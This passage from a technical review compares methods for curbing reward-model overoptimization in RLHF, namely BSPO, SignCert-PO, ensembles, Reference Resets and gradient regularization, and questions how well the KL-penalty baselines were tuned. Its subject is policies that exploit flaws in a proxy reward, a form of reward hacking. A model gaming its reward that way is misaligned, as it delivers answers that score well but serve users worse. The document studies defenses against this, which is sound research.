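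In the main experiments, the policy was Alpaca-7B and the gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The proxy reward models had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on 30,000 comparisons relabeled by the gold model. The baselines were PPO without a penalty, PPO with a constant KL weight, constrained PPO, and two ensembles of four reward models. BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and ended highest, while most of the baselines overoptimized.

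BSPO used the same settings for all three proxies, including the probability threshold and the value of −15 for unsupported tokens. This is direct evidence that the settings transfer, at least between reward models of different sizes trained on the same data. When the paper varied the threshold, values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ all worked, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ gave slower improvement. Changing the value for unsupported tokens between −10 and −25 made little difference. BSPO therefore works across at least a hundredfold range of its most sensitive setting. The paper doesn't report a matching test for the KL weight, which would show how much gold reward is lost with each step away from the best value.

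It did sweep the KL weight for another purpose, to show that BSPO avoids overoptimization at larger divergences than a KL penalty does. A strong penalty kept gold reward rising, but only near the starting policy. If gold reward depended on divergence alone, the two methods should have peaked at about the same place. (BSPO's pseudocode also keeps an ordinary KL penalty, with no weight given in the list of hyperparameters, so the new rule may not have worked entirely alone.)

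Of these four studies, the test of constrained PPO comes closest to a controlled baseline. It used ξ-PPO and set the threshold at the most cautious proxy point from several unpenalized runs. The constraint held proxy reward near that threshold, but gold reward kept changing. The paper concludes that proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimization begins.

Another possible explanation is that training had not converged. With one reward model, in theory only one policy reaches a given threshold with the least divergence, so gold reward should settle once training finds that policy. If gold reward keeps changing, the policy is still moving between versions with similar proxy rewards. The paper reports that the learned multiplier made training unstable and that answer lengths varied unpredictably. The batches were also large, so the runs had few updates and the multiplier had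 little time to settle. The result is clearer evidence against this implementation of a reward constraint than against the idea, and the paper describes no sweep of the threshold that would show how sensitive the method is to that setting.

A more realistic test used GPT-4o as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original preference data. BSPO's final policy beat the starting model in 61.5% of comparisons. PPO without a penalty won 50.8% halfway through training and 46.8% at the end, so it had overoptimized. The only baselines were unpenalized PPO and a worst-case ensemble, and a repeat on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset also had no KL-penalty baseline. The evidence that BSPO outperforms a KL penalty therefore comes only from the synthetic experiments.

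### SignCert-PO and the gap in the KL sweep

Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), from Ono and colleagues, gives less weight to answers whose update a small change in the reward model would reverse. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the advantage A of an answer is its score minus the group's average. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of A:

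Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the vector of features from which the final layer computes the score and h̄ is the group's average. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. The developer chooses what fraction of the answers in a batch should have a Δ below ε. For those answers the multiplier is negative, so training pushes against the reward model's verdict. With the fraction of 0.4 that worked best on Pythia 1B, this happens to 40% of the answers.

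In a sweep of three KL weights on Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO had the higher win rate and gold reward at 0.005 and 0.01, while both methods collapsed at 0.001. The sweep tests how well each method tolerates changes in the KL weight, but only over a narrow range.

At 0.01, the baseline's win rate peaked at 55.8%, at a divergence of around 100 nats, then fell to 21.0% by the end of training. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Stopping each baseline run at its best checkpoint would have removed about 35 of the 39 points between the two methods' final win rates. Picking that checkpoint requires gold reward, and the best of many noisy measurements slightly overstates the true win rate. Still, the final gap reflects how the two methods behave in long runs more than the quality they can reach.

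A better KL weight might have prevented the baseline's fall. Ono and colleagues tried no weights between 0.01 and 0.1, a range over which the divergence changes a hundredfold in the Gaussian example. The run at 0.01 went well past the peak. Since they selected weights by win rate, the runs at 0.1 and 0.2 can't have won more than 21%, only a little above the reference policy's 15.7%. The best weight was probably between 0.01 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues searched within that range, and their baseline won 62.2%, though with more preference data.

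SignCert-PO may itself have filled part of the gap, because it shrinks the advantages but not the KL term, which makes the penalty relatively stronger. If the advantages are normally distributed and all answers are equally far from the group's average features, a fraction of 0.4 weakens the reward's influence by about 42%, which has roughly the same effect as raising β from 0.01 to 0.017.

A stronger effective penalty doesn't fully explain the gain over the baseline. At the same divergence, the proxy agreed with the gold model more often on SignCert-PO's answers than on the baseline's. Its accuracy stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO and fell towards 50% under the baseline. Ono and colleagues also tested a simpler version that uses the size of the advantage but not the features. Its win rate was 54.3%, so the features helped somewhat, but most of the gain over the baseline's final result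 came without them.

The SignCert-PO paper's experiments with different amounts of preference data allow a rough check of transfer. The paper trains eight proxy reward models, for Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on 1, 5, 10 and 20 rounds of generated comparisons, and retunes the baseline's KL weight for each amount of data. With its fraction fixed at 0.4, SignCert-PO has an average win rate of 73.6%, against 69.3% for the baseline. Tuning the fraction for each reward model would raise SignCert-PO's average to 77.1%, so Φ for this setting is small, at about 3.4 points. However, SignCert-PO's lead over the baseline comes from the Pythia reward model with the least data, where the baseline collapsed. Without that reward model, the baseline is slightly ahead, by 76.2% to 75.6%. Most of these results come from a single seed.

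More data didn't always help SignCert-PO. With 20 rounds of comparisons on Pythia 1B, where the proxy had begun to overfit, the baseline had a win rate of 64.1%, while SignCert-PO had between 43.0% and 56.1%, depending on the fraction. A fraction that helps in one case can also have no effect or do harm in another. With one round on Pythia 1B, a fraction of 0.1 gave 20.3%, no better than the baseline. On Qwen2.5 1.5B with one round, 0.1 was the best fraction and 0.5 lowered the win rate by 12 points.

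### How the earlier mitigations fared on new models

Ono and colleagues ran BSPO and uncertainty-weighted ensembles in the same experiments, which test whether the earlier gains carry over to other models and tasks. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the gold model rated the policy's answer above the dataset's reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before RL | KL penalty | Ensemble | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
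|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

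BSPO had the best result on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11 points above a tuned penalty, and it varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points against the penalty's 3.1. But with Qwen2.5 3B it scored almost 27 points below the penalty, and on instructions it left both policies worse than before reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues found no public code for BSPO, so they wrote their own version, and they tried only three probability thresholds. The reimplementation may explain some of the poor results. Still, BSPO did not work reliably in this comparison, although it had worked with the same settings on three proxies in its own paper.

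The ensemble lost to the KL penalty on all four summarization models. This test was less favorable to ensembles than the 2023 one. Its ensemble had three members, which Coste and colleagues had found noticeably worse than four, and it subtracted the standard deviation of the scores instead of the variance. The tuning description lists the values tried for BSPO's threshold but none for the strength of the ensemble's penalty.

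The baseline's results on instructions are the clearest sign of poor tuning in any of these studies. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the penalized policy finished 11 points below the model it started from, even with the best of six KL weights. A strong enough penalty would have kept the policy at its starting point, with a score of about 37.8%, so either the sweep didn't reach such a weight or the runs had a problem unrelated to the penalty. The runs with the 2.8-billion and 3-billion models used a weight of 0.005 or 0.01, without a sweep because of the cost.

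### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues tuned their baseline more closely, and the theory behind Reference Resets makes their comparison unusually informative. If the best policy for a KL weight of β, which is proportional to ρ exp(r/β), becomes the new reference, the next optimum is

π₂ ∝ [ρ exp(r/β)] exp(r/β) = ρ exp(2r/β)

A constant weight of β/2 would give the same policy. After i rounds, the equivalent constant weight is β/i. In theory, then, a smaller constant weight can reach any policy that resets can.

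On Pythia 1B, resets achieved a higher gold reward than either a lower constant KL weight or a weight that fell during training. Resets also did better with Pythia 2.8B (76.4% to 68.5%) and Qwen2.5 0.5B (70.2% to 54.1%). Of the four policies tested on summarization, only Qwen2.5 1.5B showed no gain from resets.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter optima. At a sharp optimum, a small change to the policy's parameters causes a large drop in proxy reward. They argue that the reward model tends to be wrong at sharp optima, because true quality should not change abruptly between similar answers. In their Pythia 1B runs, the gradient first grew after each reset, and proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the reward model's predictions for the policy's current answers became more accurate. The next round therefore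 started from a policy whose answers the reward model scored more reliably.

Resets need many more training steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training rather than from the resets themselves. A constant-weight run that stops early may be far from its own optimum, which would still be a reason not to judge a KL weight by theory alone.

Gradient regularization favors flat regions directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy's gradient from the objective, and it uses no KL penalty. To estimate the effect, the code takes a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and compares the two. In one of the paper's mathematics experiments, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

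For instructions from AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and also judged the results. The table gives the percentage of answers the judge preferred to the reference answers.

| Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

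This is the fairest comparison of best results in the four studies. Each method had its own grid search at each model size, and every run stopped early based on its win rate on training prompts, so a late collapse did not lower the baseline's score. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 points on the two smaller models and 6.4 on the largest. These leads are much smaller than SignCert-PO's 39-point lead on Pythia 1B over a baseline trained without early stopping.

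Ackermann and colleagues also describe gradient regularization as robust to the accuracy of the reward model. They repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model twice more, with new reference policies, preference data and reward models. Gradient regularization had its largest lead when the reward model was weak, while resets were slightly ahead with the strongest one. The researchers retuned the settings in each repetition, so the experiment shows that the best result holds up across reward models but doesn't test whether the same settings would transfer between them.

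Gradient regularization had a larger advantage over a KL penalty when another language model judged answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% accuracy with gradient regularization and 55.5% with the KL penalty. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 41.0% and 24.2%. However, if a reward model had a region where its scores were flat but wrong, gradient regularization would steer the policy towards it, and the small gradient would wrongly suggest that training was going well. The paper reports no such case.

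### Direction of movement or a poorly tuned baseline

Ono and colleagues argue that their method controls the direction in which a policy moves, while a KL penalty controls only the distance. If that is right, no KL weight or divergence target can reproduce their method's gain. An invented example shows why. Suppose that answers vary in two independent features, a and b, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is a + b, but true quality is a − 0.2b², because b is something like length, which does harm in large amounts.

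Under any KL weight, the best policy raises the averages of a and b by the same amount t. Quality changes by t − 0.2t², and the divergence is t² nats. Quality peaks at t = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25 and a divergence of 6.25 nats. A mitigation that removed b from the reward could use all 6.25 nats to raise a, which would increase both the average of a and quality by 3.5. A controller can reach the gain of 1.25 and stay there, but it cannot distinguish a from b.

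Three results support this account. BSPO's gold reward kept rising at divergences where the KL penalty's had already started to fall. SignCert-PO kept the reward model more accurate at the same divergence. Resets beat constant KL weights that, in theory, should have reached the same policies. The last result is the hardest to attribute to tuning, because the baseline was tuned with a fine search over KL weights and the gain appeared on three of four policies.

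The evidence that the KL-penalty baseline was under-tuned is strongest in the comparisons with the largest published gaps. SignCert-PO's lead on Pythia 1B depends on a baseline that had fallen 35 points from its peak and on a sweep that skipped a tenfold range of penalty weights. On instruction following with Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO beat a baseline that did worse than no training. On summarization with the same model, the KL penalty worked and SignCert-PO had no lead.

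Both explanations are probably right, but they account for different parts of the gains. Mitigations do seem to change where the policy goes, and in the more careful comparisons the benefit ranges from nothing to about 16 points of win rate. Much of the remaining gain comes from coarse sweeps and from scoring the last checkpoint of a long run, as does, especially, the impression that a KL penalty collapses unless its weight is exactly right. A divergence target would be most likely to help with this second part.

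For claims about robustness in particular, the evidence is thinner than for claims about the best result:

| Mitigation | KL weights for the baseline | Evidence on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | swept | tolerance to the KL weight, and one longer run |
| BSPO | swept in one comparison | same settings for three proxies; tolerance of its own settings |
| SignCert-PO | six values for small models, one for larger models | tolerance over three KL weights; spread over three seeds for some models |
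| Reference Resets | searched closely | higher best results, little on robustness |
| Gradient regularization | searched for each model size | higher best results with new reward models, after retuning |

None of these studies measured Φ for both the KL weight and the mitigation's own setting, so none directly tested whether the mitigation needs less tuning.

### Distance from frontier systems

Most of the evidence in the four studies comes from policies with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The two largest policies, Alpaca-7B and a Pythia model, have about 7 billion. Ono and colleagues ran a single seed on the Pythia model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and found a win rate of 89.0% for SignCert-PO and 87.3% for the KL penalty. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, about 140 times as many as the largest of these policies, and uses 32 billion of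 them for each token. The developers of the strongest closed models don't publish the models' sizes.

The results don't show a clear trend with model size that could be extrapolated to larger models. SignCert-PO's advantage on summaries was small with Qwen2.5 3B and Pythia 6.9B, which might mean that larger models need mitigations less. But gradient regularization helped most on the largest model tested. In many of these experiments, the reward model grew along with the policy, so it is also hard to tell which model's size mattered.

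Answer length also differs. Summaries in these experiments were at most 53 or 63 tokens long, and answers to instructions had limits of between 106 and 512 tokens, whereas frontier models can write many thousands of tokens per prompt. At that length, a KL weight or a target in nats per answer from these studies would mean something quite different. So would BSPO's rule, since a longer answer has more chances to include a token that the preference data doesn't support.
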